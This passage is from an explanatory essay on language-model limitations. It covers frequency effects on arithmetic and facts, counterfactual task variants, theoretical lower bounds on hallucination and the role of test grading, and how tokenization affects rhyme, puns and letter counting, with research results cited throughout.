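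When the prompt contained two worked examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Both gaps changed little when the prompt contained sixteen examples. Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these questions right, whatever the number. The task only requires adding a zero, and Razeghi and colleagues think GPT-J probably learned this general rule, though they add that they may have counted the wrong thing.

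These results don't show that frequency causes accuracy, and the paper explicitly makes no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier for anyone than multiplying by 37. So accuracy could rise with frequency even if frequency had no effect. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23. The size of the numbers can't explain that gap, but this is only one pair.

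In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did a similar count for facts. For a question like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of the open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

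A document can mention both names without answering the question. The team checked 300 documents by hand and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. So if 10 documents are counted, about three of them might state the fact.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text. Then they chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on them.

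This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, although the deletion removed about 30% of the collection and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The experiment also compared many documents with none, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if a fact went from 10 documents to 1,000.

To check whether questions about obscure subjects are just harder, the team looked at how well people had answered one of the sets of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Because they could read the text that contained the answer, their results show that the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, but don't show whether people would remember rare facts better than models do.

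Larger models knew more rare facts, but the improvement was slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Their introduction gives a figure of $10^{15}$.) This extends the trend so far beyond the data that the estimate deserves little weight. Giving a model the right Wikipedia paragraph worked much better and removed its disadvantage on rare facts.

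The team also found that facts common in one collection of web text tend to be common in others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This makes counts from public text more useful for estimating how often a fact appears in a model's secret training data.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In base 10, 14 + 57 is 71. In base 9, each column carries at 9 instead of 10, so the answer is 72. Someone who understands carrying can do either sum, but base 10 is far more common in text.

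Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this idea to construct altered versions of eleven tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
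| Working out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | North and south swap places | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge the altered version. When the prompt did not ask for steps, GPT-4 got 100% of the additions right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9.

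A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of its errors in addition.

Another possible explanation is that the altered tasks are harder, though results for other bases suggest that this isn't the main reason. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But without steps, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8, compared with 23.4% in base 9, although base 8 is further from base 10 and its sums are no shorter. It also did better in base 16 (63.0%) than in base 11 (38.4%). Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both probably appear much more often in training text than bases 9 and 11, but none of the three companies' training data was available to confirm this.

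GPT-4's accuracy at adding in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill and some skill specific to the usual version.

The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, which will not surprise anyone who already expects models to learn narrow procedures. One could object that the result is trivial, since any learner does best at what it has practised most. Wu and colleagues reply that an ideal learner would acquire the general concept of addition and apply it in any base. They expect that people could do this with enough time, though they did not test any.

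These figures all come from early-2023 models. In later results, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared in o1, but in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 still failed most riddles altered to remove their usual trick. The failures on riddles may have a different cause from those in base 9. The altered riddles are not hard, but a model may mistake them for the familiar ones, whereas GPT-4 usually recognized that it was working in base 9 and still got the sum wrong.

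The effect of rarity on reasoning about a subject is also less clear than its effect on memory for facts. *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that earlier studies of obscure people and places concentrated on memory, and provides commonsense questions about obscure subjects to fill this gap.

### A lower limit on invented facts

When a language model hasn't learned a fact, it often gives a made-up answer instead of "I don't know." This is called hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts its training text well must hallucinate at some minimum rate. This minimum depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text.

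To see why, suppose a text has ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three are about people mentioned only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. This suggests that if we collected more statements from the same source, about 30% would be about someone new. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, and it becomes accurate when there are many statements.

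Suppose a model has learned to produce statements like those in the source. About 30% of its statements should be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, so nearly 30% of its statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala make this argument precise with four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind.
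- Everything in the training text is true.
- There are many more false claims that could be made than true ones.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training text gives no clue about which unseen claims are true.

Under these assumptions, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the rate at which the model produces false claims, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, the number of training documents. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of possible true and false claims. "Mis" is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

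This version works best when false claims far outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what someone ate for lunch, where, when and why. For birthdays there are only 364 false claims for each true one, so the third term is $300/364 = 0.82$. The bound is then below zero, and rules nothing out, unless more than 82% of the statements are about people who appear once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that suits birthdays better. It also covers answers to questions and allows the model to say "I don't know". If there are $N$ training examples and a share $sr$ of them are about questions that appear with an answer exactly once, then, again with a probability of at least 99%,

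$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ is a narrower measure of miscalibration. Suppose that $sr$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero. The minimum error rate then depends on the amount of training data:

| Training examples ($N$) | Third term | Minimum error rate |
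|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With enough data, the minimum error rate is close to 20%, the share of examples that appear once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the minimum can't be much higher. With 100 million examples, some method of training would give a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of real training text.

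### The parts played by pretraining and grading

The bound matters only if $\delta$ is small, which depends on the pretraining objective. An answer is "favoured" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is $1/364$ for birthdays. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to favoured answers and the share of the training text's answers that are favoured.

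Suppose that the model gives favoured answers a total probability of 60%, but they make up only 50% of the text. Kalai and colleagues consider what happens to the cross-entropy loss if we multiply the probabilities of all favoured answers by $s$ and rescale everything to add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A) = 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$$

where $A$ is the set of favoured answers, $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is that of the text. The slope is positive, so lowering $s$ a little would reduce the loss. The loss is therefore at a minimum only if the two shares match and $\delta$ is zero. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions provide some support, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

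A model that always output "I don't know" would never invent a fact, but it would predict its training text poorly, because people rarely write down a question just to say they can't answer it. The training objective therefore pushes the model to answer about as often as the writers of that text do, even about people it has learned nothing about.

Kalai and Vempala stress that these errors don't depend on predicting one token at a time. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a model trained to predict whole documents at once would have the same loss. The errors come from matching the distribution of the text, and next-token prediction is one way to do that.

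Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result from a more general one, which compares writing a correct answer with recognising one. They use the language model as a classifier that accepts an answer if its probability is above the cutoff, and test it on an equal mixture of correct answers and random errors. In the simplest case,

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

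where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. If the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones at all, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and nearly everything the model writes on that subject will be false. This also covers errors with other causes, such as a network that can't represent the pattern it needs.

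Pretraining alone can't explain why chat assistants still invent facts, because later training could teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of $1/365$ instead of zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

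"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% confident. Tests that score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know" do reward guessing. However, the paper's evidence that this leads models to invent facts is a survey of existing tests, and it does not include an experiment that trains models under different grading rules to see whether they invent fewer facts.

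### How much the bound explains

Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that language models will always hallucinate. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent a fact. But they show that a model can't both predict text well and avoid inventing facts. Later training can reduce these errors, but it makes the model less well calibrated.

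A more serious objection is that real facts are often not arbitrary. Someone's name gives a clue to their nationality, and people tend to eat lunch near where they work. Kalai and Vempala allow unseen facts to vary somewhat in likelihood, but this weakens the bound. *Innovation* (2026) emphasises that without the assumption that unseen facts are equally likely to come up in text, the bound depends on the size of the training text and becomes meaningless when the text is large enough. Kalai and Vempala similarly require that false claims outnumber true ones by far more than the number of training documents. This is plausible for detailed claims like the lunch example, but not for birthdays.

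The bound also can't explain why models fail on many facts that appear more than once in the training text. Some of the best-known failures are invented citations. Lawyers were fined $5,000 in 2023 for submitting research that cited nonexistent cases, and models had become notorious for inventing academic references. But most published articles probably appear several times in the training text, because authors and indexes list them. Kalai and Vempala say that there is then no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. BLOOM's accuracy was also only 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents, even though around three of those documents would have stated the answer.

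Facts that appear only once may be common even in a training text that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala argue that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once, however much data one collects. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts that appear only once.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared. They trained very simple models, which choose each item using only the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, and the smaller rise in false statements is consistent with its bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact relationship varied a lot between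 models and data, so Miao and Kearns don't recommend using the formula to predict a precise rate.

They also made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced invented facts by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In larger language models, repeating examples during a later stage of training on short biographies helped significantly in six of eight set-ups. This is the best evidence that calibration and invention are connected as the theory claims, because the researchers changed the calibration while keeping the share of facts that appeared once the same. The experiments don't show how much of the hallucination in commercial models has this cause.

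### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** The frequency effect was not a new idea in 2022. Razeghi and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers varied the training data and found that models learned frequent facts and grammatical forms better. Wu and colleagues published their hypothesis about altered tasks together with the results. The bound dates from November 2023, when invented facts were already so familiar that a dictionary had an entry for this sense of "hallucination". It is therefore a retrospective explanation of why models invent facts, but its claim that the rate rises with the share of facts that appear once was a new prediction.

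2. **When did someone test it?** The tests of the frequency effect came with the claims. Miao and Kearns tested the bound in February 2025, fifteen months after Kalai and Vempala published it.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The frequency effect rests mainly on the data, together with an assumption that models don't fully generalise from common cases. The bound rests on the loss, which produces calibration, and on the number of facts that appear once in the data. It doesn't depend on the tokenizer or the architecture. The explanation of why inventions survive post-training rests on grading, which is separate from next-token prediction.

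4. **What did the first test show?** The gaps for arithmetic were very large, but only the deletion experiment on facts gave direct evidence of cause. For the bound, the first test confirmed the direction of the effect in small, artificial settings. A mathematical proof needs no experiment to be valid, but only experiments can show whether its assumptions are close enough to reality.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The figures for base 9 and for BLOOM are too old to describe current models, and the newer results on rare and altered tasks are mixed. Retrieval can also hide gaps in a model's memory from users. The bound still applies to pretrained models that meet its assumptions, whatever their size. Chat assistants have had further training and can often search the web, so it sets no minimum for them. They did still invent facts in May 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular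 chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and all three made one up. One of them was DeepSeek-R1, so training a model to reason had not been enough to stop it.

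## Rhymes, puns and spelling in models that read tokens

Language models see plenty of rhymes in hymns, nursery rhymes and song lyrics, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole reason GPT-2 and GPT-3 rhymed badly. The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen blamed byte-pair encoding, which turns "night" and "kite" into numbers that don't show how the words sound. He argued that changes in formatting would help with some tasks, but that neither clever prompts nor larger models would improve rhyming much.

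### Alexander's withdrawn claim

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first released only a small version. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, couldn't get it to produce rhyme or metre. He assumed that a system that had never heard anything could not work out the rhythms of poetry from strings of letters. Gwern Branwen then trained the small model further on about three million lines of English poetry. Alexander withdrew his claim on 14 March in a post titled *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, saying that the model had just needed more training data.

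The retrained model could keep up iambic pentameter for many lines but had more trouble with rhyme. When Branwen prompted it with Pope's rhyming couplets, it typically produced one good couplet, rhyming "love" with "glove" or "pretence" with "sense", then stopped rhyming, lost the metre and ended in gibberish. Scott Alexander guessed that much of the training poetry was unrhymed, and that the model lacked "the will to rhyme" more than the ability.

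After seeing the failure, he originally claimed that metre and rhyme were impossible. The pentameter refuted the part about metre. The couplets are weaker evidence about rhyme, because many poems rhyme "love" with "glove", and a model could learn that pair without learning how either word sounds.

In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, Branwen credited the retrained model with subtle features like rhyming, but when he later wrote about GPT-3, he described GPT-2's tendency not to rhyme as a known problem. The GPT-2 page does discuss byte-pair encoding, but as a way to fit more text into the model's limited input.

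### From GPT-2's bad rhymes to the tokenizer

In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes how strangely GPT-2's tokenizer treats English. For example, "farther" is a single token in the middle of a sentence but becomes "F", "art" and "her" at the start of one. The post mentions Branwen's poetry project in passing but makes no prediction about rhyme.

Branwen later recalled reading about this at the time without knowing whether it mattered. GPT-2 made so many mistakes that its bad rhymes might have been just another mistake. In June 2020 he got access to GPT-3, which was 116 times larger. It wrote much better satire and parody, but its rhymes and puns had improved far less. It could define a pun well and set one up, but then choose a word with the wrong sound. This uneven improvement made him suspect the tokenizer.

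Branwen's page on GPT-3 was public by 15 July, when a post on the community site MetaFilter, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), linked to it. By 24 July a reader on Twitter had summarised its argument that tokens hide which words are alike. So people had seen GPT-2 fail to rhyme more than a year before this explanation appeared. The individual predictions are harder to date because Branwen kept revising the page, which now mentions GPT-4.

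He was sometimes tentative about the explanation. In an online discussion of the page, posting as gwern, he said GPT-3's alliterative verse improved once he gave it examples, and he named byte-pair encoding only as a possible reason.

### Why tokens might make rhyme hard

Byte-pair encoding can leave "one" and "won" with no token in common, although they sound the same. Branwen argued that a model can discover such a connection only indirectly, by noticing that certain tokens tend to occur in matching places. He thought it would have to do this for every pair of words. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of pairs is

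$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million.}$$

In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, most pairs of words don't rhyme, and many that do will never appear as a rhyme in the training text. A model that had learned how each word sounds would need only 10,000 pronunciations.

Puns also depend on knowing how words sound. A reader who can't tell that two words sound alike sees a pun as a sensible story that ends in an odd word, and Branwen suggested that GPT-3 may have learned to write humour as stories of this kind. Acrostics and anagrams depend on letters, which tokens also obscure.

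The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a model must learn rhymes pair by pair. If poems rhyme "night" with "kite" and "kite" with "white", a model could group all three words. Training text also contains pronunciation guides, and Branwen found that GPT-3 could give the phonetic spelling of more English words than he had expected. Byte-pair encoding makes sounds harder to learn, but the argument doesn't show how much harder.

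Metre is also hard to explain with the theory. It depends on syllables and stress, which tokens don't directly show either, yet the retrained GPT-2 produced it. One possible reply is that metre depends on properties of individual words, whereas rhyme requires a match between two words.

AI Weirdness' *Rhyming is hard* reports that GPT-2 failed to complete rhymes almost every time, and attributes this to irregular English spelling. A model trained only on writing has little way to know that "throw" rhymes with "dough" but not with "brow". Reading individual letters instead of tokens would not solve this problem, and might even make "brow" look like the better match for "throw".

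Russian might help to test both explanations. The Twitter user who had summarised Branwen's argument noticed that GPT-3 usually read Russian about one letter at a time, and wondered whether puns and rhymes would work better in that language. Russian words that sound alike also tend to share letters. But GPT-3 did even worse than in English, and couldn't identify which words sounded the same. This counts a little against both explanations, though Russian made up only about 0.18% of GPT-3's training data, so the model may just have had too little of it to learn from.

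### Spaces and commas

If tokens hide the letters, putting spaces between letters should help, because each letter becomes its own token. Branwen reported that GPT-3's anagrams improved considerably when he did this. Acrostics failed with ordinary formatting but worked when he exposed the relevant letters. GPT-3 also failed a letter puzzle that began "abc : abcd" until he added spaces, although spaces didn't solve every puzzle of this kind.

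The theory predicts these results, but they are informal. Branwen gave no accuracy figures. He also reported the results together with the explanation, so it's hard to tell which came first.

For arithmetic, the problem is that the tokenizer splits numbers inconsistently. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist worked out how it divides every number up to 9999 when a space comes before it:

| Number | Tokens |
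|---|---|
| 2500 | 2500 |
| 3500 | 35, 00 |
| 4500 | 4, 500 |
| 4761 | 4, 76, 1 |

A model that has learned to add 3500 to something can't reuse the same steps with 4500, because the tokens in the two numbers stand for different place values. Writing the numbers as 3,500 and 4,500 forces a break at the thousands in both. The remaining groups have at most three digits, but even these are not all split the same way. By nostalgebraist's count, 45% of three-digit numbers are a single token and 55% are two.

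Matt Brockman tested GPT-3 on thousands of sums of different sizes, with commas in the numbers. According to Branwen, the commas raised accuracy several-fold, and dollar signs raised it further. Branwen also saw the effect in a dialogue that included arithmetic. He acknowledged that writers may use commas more often when they write out arithmetic, so the gain may come partly from familiarity. The extra gain from dollar signs fits that explanation better than the one about tokens, since a dollar sign doesn't change how the digits split into tokens.

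Nogueira and colleagues (2021) found that T5, a Google model, is similarly sensitive to how numbers are written. According to Branwen's summary, ordinary decimal notation was the worst of the formats they tried, while scientific notation let T5 add and subtract 60-digit numbers accurately.

Branwen also lists rot-13 among the tasks that tokenization makes harder. But the tokenizer splits the text of every shift cipher awkwardly, so tokenization can't account for most of the gap between GPT-4's performance on common and rare shifts.

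Nostalgebraist found the way GPT's tokenizer splits numbers bizarre. But he had once thought the splitting of words looked just as limiting, and GPT had turned out to be very good with words. He concluded that perhaps the splitting didn't matter, though he couldn't see why. So a tokenizer that looks hopeless to a person may not be much of an obstacle to a model with enough text.

### Could a better prompt or a larger model fix it?

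Branwen's boldest claims were about rhyme. He argued that if the tokenizer had removed the sounds of words from the training data, prompting could not restore them, and a larger model trained on the same tokens would improve only slightly. He expected GPT-3 to produce some common rhymes from memory but to fail when someone asked for new ones or chose the words to rhyme.

His attempts to make GPT-3 rhyme supported the claim about prompts. He tried adding phonetic spellings at the beginnings and ends of lines, marking rhymes within lines, and separating letters with spaces. None produced the large improvement he had seen with anagrams and arithmetic. Other users tried hard to prove him wrong and, by his account, failed.

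However, this result would also fit other explanations. Spaces helped with anagrams, which depend only on letters. If they don't help with rhyme, the reason may be that GPT-3 never learned how letters correspond to sounds, because it rarely saw separate letters in training, or that English spelling is a poor guide to sound, as AI Weirdness suggested. Branwen said that he could not test how GPT-3 would rhyme with a proper encoding, which would have required training a model on one.

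He also pointed to Wang and colleagues (2021), who trained GPT-2 further on more than 2,000 limericks. In his summary, the model wrote lines that were too long and didn't rhyme unless the researchers added a rhyming dictionary and forced the model to use it. Its few successes were copies of training examples. This confirms that GPT-2 was bad at rhyme, but 2,000 limericks are far less text than the three million lines in Branwen's own project, so the experiment is weak evidence of what more data would do.

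Early evidence on scale supported Branwen's view. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and was considerably better overall, but he reported that it could not write rhyming poetry either.

### ChatGPT starts to rhyme

ChatGPT could write long stretches of correctly rhymed verse when OpenAI released it in November 2022. This surprised Branwen, who wondered whether OpenAI had changed the tokenizer or added a rhyming dictionary. Jan Leike, who worked on the model's training, said he knew of nothing like that.

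Branwen concluded that ChatGPT had not learned to rhyme in general. He thought it had memorised more rhyming pairs than he had believed possible, and that later training had taught it to use only those pairs. People who rate poems can easily tell whether a poem rhymes, and tend to prefer those that do. Developers use these ratings to train a second model that scores the chatbot's outputs. That model also reads tokens, so it can recognise only the rhymes it has memorised. The chatbot therefore scores best when it writes simple quatrains with safe rhymes.

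This would explain why ChatGPT rhymed even when it shouldn't. Walt Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse, but when Sawicki and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models 17 of his poems as examples, only about 25% of the results departed from the usual rhymed style. ChatGPT also repeated itself when other researchers asked it for jokes, with the same 25 making up over 90% of the 1,008 it gave.

These results show that post-training narrowed what the models wrote, but not that the rhymes came from a memorised list, because a model with perfect information about how words sound could write quatrains just as often. Branwen's evidence for memorisation came from informal tests. For example, he asked ChatGPT to explain a pun he had made about crossing a road and got six different explanations, all wrong.

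Another reader tried ChatGPT on unusual words and reported that it got many rhymes right and made a few strange mistakes. Branwen replied that the test was too easy because the model could still choose its own answer. A fair test would give it two words and ask whether they rhyme, or use invented words that could not be in the training text.

That is a sensible test of whether a model knows how words sound, but it doesn't measure how good the poems are. Someone who had read only that larger models would bring minor gains would not have expected ChatGPT's verse. Branwen's page makes an exception for memorised rhymes but states no limit to it, so any amount of fluent rhyming could count as memorised until someone runs the stricter test.

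Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was not as prone to rhyming. Branwen agreed that Claude was very good at poetry and attributed the difference to how Anthropic collected feedback. He also suspected that ChatGPT was planning its rhymes, and Anthropic researchers have since found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line.

In later comments, Branwen described GPT's tokenizer as a quick hack that OpenAI had never meant to be important. Better poetry would earn the company little, so he expected the problem to last until an unrelated change removed it. He also pointed out that errors can persist after their cause is gone. GPT-3 once generated the false claim that no African country's name begins with "K", websites quoted it, and search engines picked it up. A future model that reads single letters could learn the same error from those pages, and people probably wouldn't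 trace it to a tokenizer.

### Looking for sounds inside the models

More recent experiments look for knowledge of sound in a model's internal numbers. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which represents each incoming token as a list of 2,048 numbers called an embedding. They trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict from a word's embedding which speech sounds the word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used random embeddings.

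A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also changed the embeddings. The probe provides a direction for each sound. To change a vowel, they computed

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

where $E$ is the word's embedding, $\xi$ is the direction for its actual vowel, $\mu$ is the direction for a different one, and $c$ sets the size of the change. They asked for rhymes with "leet" while shifting its vowel towards the one in "let". As $c$ grew, the model's answers tended to switch from words with the first vowel to words with the second.

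This is strong evidence against purely pair-by-pair learning. If the model had learned only a list of rhyming pairs, we wouldn't expect one direction to represent a vowel across many different words. The vowels were also arranged partly like those on a linguist's chart, which is based on tongue position. Llama 3.2 reads ordinary subword tokens and is far smaller than GPT-3, so a model can learn sounds without reading individual letters or being as large as GPT-3. Nobody ran this test on GPT-3, so it may have had similar knowledge and used it badly.

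Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether tokens make a difference. They used 200 rhyming pairs and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, and excluded rhymes whose last three letters were the same, so that spelling would give little away. They then trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart, first with normal text and then with a slash between letters, which forces the tokenizer to separate them. These are the results for the layer of each model where the probe did best:

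| Model | Parameters | Normal text | Letters separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-neo | 2.7 billion | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79.8% | 85.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the tokens change, not the words or the model, so this is a much better test of Branwen's mechanism than comparing one model with another. It is still imperfect, because slashes also give the network more positions at which to process each word. Separating the letters helped all four models, but it helped the two larger and newer ones less, and these had apparently learned more about sound despite their tokens.

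Google's ByT5 reads text as bytes, so each English letter is one unit. Its small version has only 300 million parameters, but the probe reached 80.1% on it, about the same as on Mistral. This comparison is only suggestive, because ByT5 also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to its input.

Liao and Shi also examined how well token boundaries match syllables. "Musical" has the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal", but a tokenizer might split it into "mus" and "ical". The two splits disagree at three of the six gaps between letters, so the mismatch is $3/6 = 0.5$. In most of the models, probes for pronunciation and syllable counts worked better on words where tokens and syllables matched. Those words might also be easier for other reasons, and the researchers describe most of their analysis as correlational.

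Slashes did not reliably help when the team asked models directly whether two words rhymed. This resembles Branwen's experience with GPT-3. The models may have the information in their middle layers but not have learned to use it in an answer.

Further training worked better. Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 on 1,200 examples that used phonetic spelling to answer questions about rhymes, syllables and pronunciation, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The model improved on all three tasks with its tokenizer unchanged, but lost about one percentage point on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Branwen had similarly suggested adding phonetic transcriptions to the training text so that a model could learn which words sound alike.

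None of these results come from the leading models. Liao and Shi tested no model larger than eight billion parameters, and they describe benchmarks for this kind of knowledge as still at an early stage. *Phun-Bench* (2026) adds a Chinese benchmark, with tasks on words that sound the same, rhyming sentences and similar sounds. It also evaluates models that process audio, and describes this approach as a promising way to improve performance.

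### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** Alexander and Branwen both started from failures they had already seen, so their accounts of bad rhyming are retrospective explanations. Branwen's claims about future prompts and larger models were real predictions. He probably made them before ChatGPT, since they treat other users' failures with GPT-3 as current, but the revisions to his page make the exact date uncertain.

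2. **When did someone test it?** Alexander's claim lasted a few weeks. Branwen and other users tried spaces, commas and rhyming prompts on GPT-3 soon after its release. The claim about scale met its first serious challenge in ChatGPT, and the work on sounds inside models came in 2025 and 2026.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** Branwen's argument rests on the tokenizer. A model could predict the next letter with the same cross-entropy loss and avoid the problem, so this is not a weakness of next-token prediction as such. AI Weirdness blamed the data instead, because English spelling is irregular whatever the tokenizer does.

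4. **What did the first test show?** Spaces and commas gave large improvements, though only the test of commas involved thousands of examples. Rhyme did not respond to the same treatment, which left it unclear whether tokens, spelling or something else was mainly to blame.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The claim that tokens make rhyme harder than it would otherwise be has good support in models of up to eight billion parameters, although the effect looks smaller in the newer ones. The claim that scale would bring only minor gains did badly as a forecast of what models would write. That doesn't prove that scale was the cause, because post-training and data changed along with size. Whether the largest models can judge rhymes and explain puns they have never met is a separate question, and fluent poems can't answer it. For acrostics, the tokenizer is clearly no longer a firm barrier, since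 o1 was already almost perfect at second-letter acronyms in 2024.

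## Counting the letters in a word

A Mastodon post that went viral in August 2024 showed ChatGPT wrongly answering that "strawberry" has two r's, then repeating this when the user asked if it was sure. According to the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), the user then asked about "straw" and "berry" separately. ChatGPT found one r in "straw" and two in "berry" and added them up to three, but still said that "strawberry" had only two.

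The usual explanation is that tokens hide a word's letters, much as they hide the sounds that make words rhyme. Something else probably went wrong here too, since ChatGPT got the right count for each half. It may just have repeated the answer it had already given twice. But experiments on thousands of words also suggest that hidden letters only partly explain these errors.

### How a tokenizer splits "strawberry"

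GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* GPT-4's older tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry". In both cases the model receives three numbers, which don't show how many r's the word contains.

The split also depends on capital letters, punctuation and whether there is a space before the word. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list variants of "strawberry" that together use 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 separate entries in GPT-4's vocabulary, and a model has to learn the spelling of each one. They argue that this makes learning to spell inefficient, but don't claim that it makes learning impossible.

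Boman points out that a model doesn't need to see individual letters to count them. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{st}) + \#_r(\text{raw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3$$

A model could count the letters in a word by storing how often each letter occurs in each token, then adding the counts for the word's tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 2.6 million small numbers, most of them zero. A model with billions of parameters has room for them. But ordinary text seldom mentions how many r's a word contains, so learning such a table would do little to improve the model's next-token predictions during training.

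### Warnings before the example was famous
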